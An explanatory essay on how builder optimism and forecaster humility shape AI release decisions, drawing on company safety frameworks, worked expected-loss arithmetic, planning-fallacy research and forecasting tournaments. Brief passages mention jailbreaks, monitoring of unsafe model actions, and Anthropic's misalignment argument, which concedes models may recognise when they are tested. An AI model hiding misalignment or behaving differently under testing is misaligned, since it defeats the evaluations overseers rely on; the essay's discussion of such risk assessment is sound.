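# Builder optimism and forecaster humility inside AI companies

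## What do builders and risk forecasters each contribute to a release decision?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train large AI models and then decide whether, when and on what terms to let other people use them. Two habits of mind influence that decision. Builder optimism is the expectation, common among people making a product, that it will work, arrive on time and cause only manageable problems. Forecaster humility is the practice of stating predictions as probabilities, with ranges wide enough to reflect how much the forecaster doesn't know.

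At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### From training to release

A company makes release decisions under its safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, lists the usual contents of these frameworks, including the timing of tests, the conditions for halting development, and arrangements for oversight.

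OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, divides a model's path to release into research, use by employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Researchers first train the model in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Before employees elsewhere in the company may use it, staff test whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring systems catch unsafe actions. Employees then use it on company systems, and staff examine the alerts from that period, alongside further tests, before the public gets access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

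Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a dangerous level of ability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for an internal group of safety advisers. The advisers either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and costlier evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, in which they list the ways severe harm could occur, match a safeguard to each, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. The advisers then recommend release, more testing, or release on other terms, such as to a narrower group of users. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The advisers cannot block that decision,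 though the board may reverse it.

When a company releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. The company writes the card itself and may redact it. OpenAI promises to include the scope of the tests, the results and its reasons for deploying. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also requires staff to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

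Employees do most of this work, an arrangement that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares to checking one's own homework. According to the paper, most outside assessors still rely on public information and products. That has begun to change. In November 2026 OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

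A written procedure is weaker evidence than a record of what people did, and OpenAI has said it will revise this one. At other companies, even the procedure is unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Most companies used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

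### What each brings to the table

Builders know what they changed in the model's training, which faults surprised them and which they could fix within a week. A forecast based on such details of one's own plan takes the inside view, while one based on how similar past projects (the reference class) turned out takes the outside view.

Anthropic has published an inside-view forecast together with its outcome. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic had a technical path in mind and expressed "moderate confidence", but warned that research progress is hard to predict. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give the completion date as 6 October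 2026, almost three months early. Someone taking the outside view would have started by asking how often research teams hit targets they set more than ten months ahead.

The builders were right, but one success is weak evidence about their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy will happen. Checking calibration requires many numerical forecasts, because nobody can score "moderate confidence" without knowing what percentage it stands for.

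The jailbreak project was safety work, and the people doing it reasoned as builders do. Job titles are generally a poor guide to mindset, since many safety researchers train models and write the software that monitors them, and many engineers worry about what they are making. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he began working on the risks of AI in 2016. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution", a phrase OpenAI now quotes in its policy proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in the same paragraph for continuing to build AI and for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Such statements are easy to make and don't show how anyone votes when a launch is due, but they make it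 hard to divide the staff into builders and forecasters.

The word "optimism" is confusing because it can mean either drive or a favourable estimate of the odds. An engineer may give a project one chance in five and still work hard on it because success would be worth far more than the effort. Her drive is strong, and her estimate may be accurate. Another engineer may put the chance at 90% when comparable projects succeed half the time. That estimate is too high, however useful the energy behind it. A company needs drive to get a difficult safeguard built at all, and an accurate estimate to know whether it will work.

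Humility also differs from pessimism. Pessimism is a high estimate of harm, while humility is a wide range of uncertainty around any estimate, high or low. Someone who is certain that a release will end in disaster is pessimistic but not humble. It is also possible to be humble and fairly optimistic, by thinking the danger is probably tiny but being unable to rule out that it is large. OpenAI has sometimes acted on this kind of doubt, without needing to believe that its models were dangerous. It treated them as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

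### A worked release decision

Suppose that delaying a model costs 10 units, and that the delay removes a possible harm that would cost 1,000. The units could be money or any other common measure of loss. If the probability of the harm is *p*, releasing now carries an expected loss of 1,000 × *p*, and waiting costs 10 for certain. Release pays only if

1,000 × *p* < 10, that is, if *p* < 1%.

A builder who puts the probability at 0.5% expects to lose 5 units by releasing and ships, while a forecaster who puts it at 2% expects to lose 20 and waits. Neither is being reckless or timid, since both apply the same rule to the same losses. They reach opposite decisions because their estimates differ by 1.5 percentage points, a gap far too small for anyone to measure before launch.

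Now take a third person, who is 90% sure that the risk is only 0.1% but gives a 10% chance to its being 20%. This person's average risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.09% + 2% = 2.09%.

The expected loss from release is 20.9 units, so this person should wait, even though the loss they think most likely is far below the threshold. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the unlikely case, so with these stakes, being 90% sure that the model is safe is not enough to justify releasing it. They would need to assign the unlikely case a probability below about 4.5%.

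Humility can sometimes favour release. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1.2% and a 40% chance that it is 0.1%, their average estimate is 0.76%. They should release, even though the value they think most likely is above the release threshold. However, when the most likely risk is already close to zero, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower, so for rare disasters, allowing for uncertainty usually raises the average.

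A wide range also makes evidence valuable to the humble person, but not to the pessimist. If a quick, reliable test could reveal whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, the third person would then release nine times in ten, at an expected loss of 1 unit, and wait one time in ten, at a loss of 10. The average loss is 1.9 units, compared with 10 for waiting without the test, so the test is worth up to 8.1 units. A pessimist who is certain that the risk is exactly 2.09% would also wait, but the test would be worth nothing to them. The advisers' option of asking for further evaluation therefore makes sense only for people with some doubt about the risk.

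Builders can change the risk itself. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and test the system. Suppose the example also includes a safeguard that costs 3 units and cuts the risk by nine tenths. For the forecaster, the risk falls from 2% to 0.2%, and releasing with the safeguard costs 3 + 2 = 5 units, compared with 10 for waiting. For the builder, it falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the total is 3.5 units, compared with 5 for releasing without the safeguard. Both now want to release with the safeguard, although they still disagree about the probability. Such a safeguard may be the best thing a builder can contribute to the decision, provided it works as well as its makers expect, and that expectation is also a forecast.

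The arithmetic also assumes that waiting removes the harm entirely. If a delay removes only half of the risk, the break-even risk rises from 1% to 2%, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer either course. The case for waiting is therefore incomplete until someone explains what will happen during the delay.

### What people can disagree about

People who reach different answers in this example may disagree about the evidence, the probability, the size of the loss, or who would bear it.

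A dispute about evidence concerns what the tests found, or whether they could have detected a dangerous skill at all. A low score may mean that a model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to draw it out, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. More testing can often settle the matter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattack. By 1 September OpenAI had run further evaluations, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

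People who accept every test result can still disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, because a test of ability does not measure how often one follows. Anthropic's argument about misalignment, in which a model's aims differ from what its makers intended, leaves room for such disagreement. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive form of misalignment that it has failed to notice. It bases this on four lines of evidence, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

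How strong a case four modest reasons make depends on how independent they are. For example, if a model is initially as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each piece of evidence is four times as likely if the model is safe, then four fully independent pieces lower the chance of danger to about 0.4%. If all four repeat the same information, the chance falls only to 20%. The worked example's 1% threshold lies between those figures, so two careful readers could accept every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether the model meets it. A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested could make the pieces overlap, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

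The size of the loss matters as much as its probability, and so does who bears it. Neither tests nor better forecasts can settle these questions. If the harm in the example were 100 units instead of 1,000, the line would move to 10%, and both the builder and the forecaster would ship. Brundage and colleagues point out that people outside the companies receive the benefits and bear the risks of outcomes they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. If the company would suffer only 200 of the 1,000 units itself, and counted only those, its line would rise to 5%. The forecaster at 2% would then have to approve a release whose expected harm to everyone exceeds its benefit.

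Counting outsiders' losses in full can also favour release, because delay harms them too. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its own research from the tighter security it adopted in the summer of 2026, when it also paused some training for two weeks. Users instead lose the benefits of using the model. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) credits people using Claude with finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. It also says the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. Anthropic chose these examples to show its products at their best, and they don't measure what would be lost if the next model were delayed by a month. Still, if outsiders lost 30 units from delay on top of the company's 10, the threshold for release would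 be 4% with every loss counted, and the forecaster whose estimate is 2% should ship.

Outsiders can rarely tell which risk threshold a company is using. Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies stated a maximum acceptable risk, expressed as a probability and a severity, and all twelve scored below 25% on that criterion.

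## Why are people who build things optimistic, and when does it help them?

A company can easily check its forecast of how long a piece of work will take, but it can seldom check its estimate of a release's risk, because serious harm is rare. Psychologists have compared forecasts of completion time with results for decades. Most of the people they studied were students with assignments to finish, so the findings apply to AI developers only by analogy, but they show how people come to believe in their own plans.

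### Why plans run late

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the term "planning fallacy" for underestimating a project's time, cost or trouble despite knowing that similar projects overran. They attributed it to the inside view, in which people predict from the details of their own plan. Each thing that might disrupt the plan looks unlikely when considered alone, but a building opens on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. With ten such conditions, each independent and 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. People are bad at judging how small risks add up. When they add slack, they usually add too little, because they start from the planned date and stay close to it.

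In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the last term of an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, and their estimates for if everything went as badly as it could averaged 48.6. They took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than a third finished by their best estimate, and only about half by their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two terms later, so the real gap was wider.

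The forecasts were still useful. Students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. A supervisor who knew that students usually ran three weeks over could have added three weeks to each estimate and predicted the finish dates fairly well.

In another of their studies, students were on average 74% sure of finishing a piece of academic work by the time they predicted, but only 37% finished by then. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were as optimistic as those who didn't, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the result.

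Buehler and colleagues then asked students to think aloud while making a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, while only 3% were about what might go wrong and 1% were about past problems. The researchers next tested whether reminding people of their record would help, using 123 students who had to complete an hour-long computer tutorial within one or two weeks. One group made a prediction without prompting. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

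| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made almost no difference, and the students' explanations for being late suggest why. Those who finished late gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to the task than the causes given by those who finished on time. A student who blames last term's lateness on a broken printer has no reason to expect the same trouble this term.

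Linking the past to the present removed the bias, but the predictions missed by as much as before and were now about as likely to be too late as too early. That would help a company planning fifty projects, since the errors would roughly cancel, but it would do much less for one planning a single launch. Other people who predicted how long these students would take made more use of past experience, but they guessed too long.

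### When the forecaster knows the odds

People sometimes ignore a good outside view even when a colleague offers it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique, and so take the inside view. Their best-known example comes from Kahneman's own work, and the online post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes it at length.

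In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making for Israel's education ministry. After a year's work he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average in resources and potential.

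The team had professional expertise in forecasting and no one disputed the figures, but no one proposed abandoning the project. They stopped discussing the forecast and carried on, and the work took about eight more years. The expert had known the record of other teams but didn't mention it until Kahneman asked about it.

The story is an illustration and proves little about how accurate the outside view usually is. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the close match in this case a fluke, though he expects a well-chosen reference class to put a forecast in roughly the right region.

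Some forecasts are optimistic on purpose. In a reply to Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 article, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, argued that *Delusions of Success* had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Past data will help a sincere planner more than one who needs an early date to win funding, because the second planner can choose to compare the project only with past projects that support that date.

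Rewards also affect forecasts. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* attributes underestimates partly to the pleasure of expecting an easy task, and draws on experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the error and paying them to finish quickly increased it. A company that rewards early launches may therefore get less reliable launch dates. Discussing the schedule in a meeting may not help. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, people who estimated times in a group were more optimistic, and their notes dwelt on their own skill and their team-mates' apparent ability. The researchers suggested combining individual forecasts instead, though the average will still be too optimistic if everyone's forecast is.

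Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on reducing errors of judgement, only two of which involved group decisions. Release decisions usually involve many people, so most of this research applies to them only indirectly.

### Correcting a forecast

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine the two views. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds out how outcomes in that class vary, makes an intuitive estimate, judges how reliable such estimates are, and adjusts the estimate towards the class average.

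Suppose a team plans six weeks of testing for a new model, and ten earlier rounds of testing overran by 0, 10, 20, 30, 35, 45, 60, 80, 100 and 150%. The median overrun is 40%, halfway between the fifth and sixth figures. The corrected estimate is

6 × 1.4 = 8.4 weeks.

That gives the team only about an even chance of finishing on time. Eight of the ten rounds overran by 80% or less, so if the team wants to be 80% confident, it might allow 6 × 1.8 = 10.8 weeks.

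Even this is slightly too hopeful, because ten rounds are a small sample. If the next round is like the others, its overrun is equally likely to fall in any of the eleven gaps around the ten past results, whether below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. The chance that it falls below the eighth result is therefore 8/11, or 73%, and the chance that it falls below the ninth is 9/11, or 82%. To be at least 80% confident, the team should allow for the ninth result, an overrun of 100%. That means planning for 12 weeks instead of six, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the original plan.

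The builders may object that this round will be different. Perhaps they have automated half of the tests and expect an overrun of only 10%. Kahneman and Tversky's method gives their opinion as much weight as its record justifies. If the team's past estimates varied about as much as the results did, the calculation is

corrected overrun = class average + *r* × (team's estimate − class average),

where *r* is the correlation between past estimates and results. If *r* is zero, the team's opinion contains no information and the class average stands. If *r* is 1, the forecaster can accept the opinion in full. The ten overruns average 53%, more than the median because of the one very late round. With a correlation of 0.5, the corrected overrun is

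53% + 0.5 × (10% − 53%) = 31.5%,

which gives an expected duration of about 7.9 weeks. The builders' inside knowledge has shortened the forecast, though by less than they hoped.

The difficult step is choosing the reference class. Including every kind of software test supplies plenty of data, much of it irrelevant, while a class limited to tests on closely related models is more relevant but may contain only three cases. Kahneman and Tversky recommended comparing percentage overruns instead of costs or dates, since projects with little else in common often overrun by similar percentages. This helps with a new technology, but if a model has a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, the testers may need new kinds of test, and the old overruns could be a poor guide.

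Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, but governments have since used versions of it. Collins's *The outside view* describes how planners used Flyvbjerg's database of major projects to adjust cost estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. The tram still opened years late and hundreds of millions of pounds over budget. An adjusted forecast can be badly wrong about a single project, so the method's value depends on whether it reduces errors across many projects.

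### Who starts a venture

Builders may also be optimistic because optimists are the people who choose to build. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most by starting or buying a firm. On average, the owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 of succeeding and a business like theirs 5.9. A third put their own chances at 10 in 10. While 68% thought their odds were better than those of similar firms, 5% thought they were worse.

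The owners' confidence was almost unrelated to how well prepared they were. Earlier research had linked success to factors such as education, relevant experience, partners and starting capital, but together these explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in confidence.

How wrong the owners were depends on what counts as success. Cooper and colleagues cite studies in which half or more of new businesses closed or changed hands within five years, which would make the owners' average estimate of 81% at least 30 points too high. But some people sell or close a business that has done well. Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, cite a later finding that about half of firms closed within four years, and that owners considered about two-thirds of those closures unsuccessful. By that measure, about a third of firms failed, and the owners' average estimate was about 14 points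 too high.

The survey also can't show what these people believed before they committed. The typical owner had been in business for a year and was working at least 60 hours a week. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the owners may have bolstered their decision after making it, by coming to see it as better than it had seemed before.

Founders can be too optimistic as a group even when the people who consider starting a venture are accurate on average. Suppose 90 people are considering a venture, and each has a 40% chance of success. Thirty of them put their chance at 20%, thirty at 40% and thirty at 60%, so the average estimate is exactly right. If people go ahead only when they think success is more likely than not, the thirty who said 60% become founders, and about twelve of them succeed. A survey of founders would show that they overestimate their chances by 20 points.

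Hogarth and Karelaia make a more general version of this argument. In their model, each person receives an imperfect signal of their own skill and enters a market if the signal is strong enough. Some people with too little skill enter and fail, while some with enough skill wrongly doubt it and stay out. Observers count only the failures, because the other businesses never started. Both mistakes happen even when people are underconfident on average. Advising all founders to be less confident could therefore prevent some failures but also keep out more people who would have succeeded. Better information about each person's skill would reduce both mistakes.

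The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested overconfidence in an experiment, reported in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Players started each round with $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The top-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Entrants as a group therefore broke even when they exceeded the market's capacity by five, and lost money if any more joined. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on skill at puzzles or a quiz in others.

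More players entered when skill decided the ranking, and entry was highest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. Players predicted the number of competitors fairly well, so they don't seem to have entered because they expected few. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the volunteers hadn't considered how good the other volunteers would be. Someone who knows more about sport than most people may be only average among people who came for a sports quiz. The same could happen to a talented engineer who joins a company full of talented engineers and competes with other companies like it.

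The finding has not held up well. Six of the original eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, ran a close version with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of extra entry when skill mattered. Self-selection reduced entry in their version, mainly because the women who volunteered scored lower on the quiz than the male volunteers and sensibly stayed out more often. In a second experiment, which replaced the quiz with addition problems, they found neither effect. Hogarth and Karelaia also dispute Camerer and Lovallo's interpretation. People have some idea of their own skill but none of their luck in a random draw, and in a small market that extra information can justify more entry even if nobody is overconfident.

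Self-selection is a better supported explanation for builders' optimism than the claim that founders are overconfident by nature, and it applies to both sides of an argument about release. People who think a technology will work are more likely to take jobs building it, and people who think it is dangerous are more likely to take jobs assessing the danger. A company that compares its product team with its safety team may therefore be comparing one group that is too confident the technology will work with another that is too confident it is dangerous. The average of their views needn't be right either, because it depends on how many of each the company hired.

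### Choosing and carrying out

A person's optimism can also change as a project proceeds. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes the deliberative mindset of someone still choosing a goal from the implemental mindset of someone already carrying it out. According to Gollwitzer and Keller's *Mindset Theory* (2016), people who are still choosing weigh pros and cons equally and judge realistically how hard a goal will be. Once they have decided and begun to plan when, where and how to act, they give the pros more weight, feel more in control and become less open to other information. In this theory, the change is useful. According to Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), people who keep questioning a decision can undermine their own efforts to carry it out.

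Researchers produce the two mindsets with short exercises. In the exercises Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) describe, one group lists the good and bad consequences of a decision, both short-term and long-term. The other group typically plans the steps towards a goal it has already chosen. The mindset carries over into later, unrelated tasks, so researchers can measure its effects there.

In 1989, Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney had participants try pressing and not pressing a button, and judge how much control they had over whether a light came on. In the crucial condition, the light came on often whatever they did. *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control* (Gollwitzer, 2003) explains the hypothesis that people weighing a decision would judge their control accurately, while people planning would overestimate it. The results supported this. Because participants had no control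 in that condition, the experiment could show that the planners were wrong as well as more hopeful.

Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, extended the idea to how people see themselves and their future. Participants who had been deliberating reported worse moods, thought less well of themselves and felt more at risk than those who had been planning. A third study checked that the exercises resembled making and carrying out real decisions. Taylor and Gollwitzer concluded that people think fairly realistically while setting goals and more positively while pursuing them. The evidence for realism is weaker here than in the button experiment, because a lower opinion of oneself isn't necessarily more accurate, and deliberation may make people gloomier as well as better judges.

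Later experiments found similar effects on schedules. *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction* (Brandstätter, Giesinger and colleagues, 2015) found, in a study of 151 people, that those in an implemental mindset expected to reach their personal goals sooner. In a second experiment, 78 people predicted when they would return a report, and the effect appeared only among those with little motivation to return it. People who build AI models are usually highly motivated, so the effect on their schedules might be small.

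Optimism may also improve results. Armor and Taylor (2003), in *The Effects of Mindset on Behavior*, had some participants weigh whether to take part in a campus scavenger hunt and others plan how to do it. The planners expected to do better, and they did. Their higher expectations appeared to account for part of the difference, though planning a search probably helps whatever the planner expects.

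In Buehler and colleagues' tutorial experiment, by contrast, making students less optimistic did not noticeably slow them down. The students with the most realistic forecasts finished after 7.0 days on average, compared with 6.8 for those who received no prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. The two results may be compatible, because extra effort can win a scavenger hunt, while an hour-long tutorial with a fixed deadline gives people little reason to hurry. Deadlines did change when students finished, so a manager who wants urgency could set a deadline and ask separately for an honest forecast.

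Experiments with several kinds of task support mindset theory, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one experiment. But much of the evidence comes from Gollwitzer, Taylor and their collaborators, some of the samples are small, and testing the theory on a new task does not replicate an earlier experiment. The evidence would be more convincing if independent laboratories repeated the original procedures on large samples. It is also uncertain whether a mindset produced by a few minutes of writing resembles the outlook of an engineer who has spent a year on a product.

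If the theory is right, the same person can give a realistic forecast before committing to a project and an optimistic one afterwards, so a company should ask for the forecast first. People who have just spent an hour planning a launch might also underestimate its risks if asked about them next. A good mood can distort judgement too. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, gave people an unexpected gift before a general-knowledge quiz, which made them overconfident about their answers. The effect disappeared when participants had to think about why they were in a good mood.

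However, people know least about a product before they build it, and a forecast made before training can't account for what the finished model does. A company could keep the early forecast as a baseline and require anyone who later lowers the risk estimate to name the evidence for the change. It could also ask for a new estimate from someone who knows the results but has no part in carrying out the launch.

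### Does it pay to underestimate the difficulties?

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman made the best-known case that underestimating a project's difficulties can help the people building it. He had studied eleven development projects financed by the World Bank, including a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The mill depended on local bamboo, which flowered and died soon after production began. The managers found other supplies and kept the mill running. Planners who had foreseen the loss might never have built it. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand". People underestimate the difficulties of a project, commit to it, and then solve the problems with an ingenuity they had also underestimated.

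The argument works only if the hidden ingenuity is worth at least as much as the hidden difficulties cost. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 and bring benefits of 120, but it costs 150. An accurate cost forecast would have stopped it. The mistake produces a gain of 20 if the managers' ingenuity raises the benefits to 170, but a loss of 30 if the benefits stay at 120.

In 2016 Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea that unexpected benefits make up for unexpected costs. They found this pattern in about 22% of the 2,062 projects they studied. In the other 78%, optimism had led planners into projects that turned out worse than they expected. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein see this as the planning fallacy on a large scale, and suggest that people remember the successful cases because they make good stories.

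Lavagnon Ika, who studies development projects, objected that comparing results with the original forecasts mostly tests whether managers kept to their plans. Hirschman was interested in a project's long-run value, including unplanned benefits. The objection has some merit, since a project can disappoint its planners and still be better than nothing. A sample of completed projects also leaves out those that planners rejected because they foresaw the difficulties, and some of those might have succeeded. But anyone relying on the hiding hand for a particular project needs a reason to think that project is among the minority that benefit from it, and eleven case studies don't provide one.

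A better argument for optimism is that it can partly correct excessive caution. Kahneman and Lovallo thought that managers are often too timid because they judge each risk separately. A manager may refuse an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 100. Yet ten such bets, if independent, would bring in 500 on average and lose money overall only about 17% of the time. An overly optimistic forecast might persuade the manager to accept them. This works when the company makes many bets, no single loss can ruin it, and the bets don't all fail together.

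Optimism can also benefit other people. Suppose a venture costs its founder 1, has a 20% chance of success, and would pay the founder 4 if it succeeded. The founder's expected return is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the cost, so a realist stays out. But if success would be worth 8 to society as a whole, including the founder, the expected return to everyone is 1.6, and the venture is worth trying. An optimist who puts the chance of success at 30% expects a return of 1.2 and goes ahead, which benefits other people on average even though the forecast is wrong.

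Now suppose that each failure also costs outsiders 2. The founder's calculation doesn't change, so the optimist still goes ahead. For society the expected result is

0.2 × 8 − 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.

The same overestimate that makes up for benefits a founder would not receive can also lead the founder to take risks that harm other people. The business owners surveyed by Cooper and colleagues bore much of their own risk. They worked long weeks, and about two-thirds had invested at least $10,000. Researchers who spend six months on a safeguard that doesn't work also lose mainly their own time and their employer's money, so their optimism may be worth encouraging. But if the company releases a model because its builders wrongly expect the safeguard to work, much of the loss may fall on people who had no say in the decision.

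## Who has forecast AI better, its builders or professional forecasters?

People at AI companies have a mixed record of forecasting AI, although they might be expected to overestimate it if optimists are the people who choose to build. A forecast can be about what a model will be able to do, how much it will help people and by when, or how much harm it will cause, and someone can be good at one kind and bad at another.

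### What models would be able to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, including four about tests of AI ability. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

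| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts about a 1 in 500 chance. But the results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped on every test, so each group made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

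The experts came closer on AI, perhaps partly because experts generally expect faster progress. The same tendency made them less accurate on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

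Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did no better than extending the trend.

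The tournament's experts were specialists and not necessarily people who build AI, so it says more about outsiders' caution than about builders' accuracy. The institute's later panel allows a rough comparison with the builders' leaders. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carried a $1 million prize. If the chance is the same in each of the fifteen years from 2026 to 2040, that works out at

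1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6% a year.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. After the olympiad result, this looks like the same error again, although events with a 6% chance do happen. AI has moved faster than the panel expected, but it has not yet become the superintelligence the leaders described.

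The panel has also underestimated the pace of progress over shorter periods. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its members about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes human experts. At 80% reliability, the record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June, reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours. In eighteen days, the record had risen by about four-fifths of the increase that either group expected by the end of December.

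Measurement delays may explain part of that jump. METR skips some models and can take a long time to publish results for others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a model could become too capable for the test to measure.

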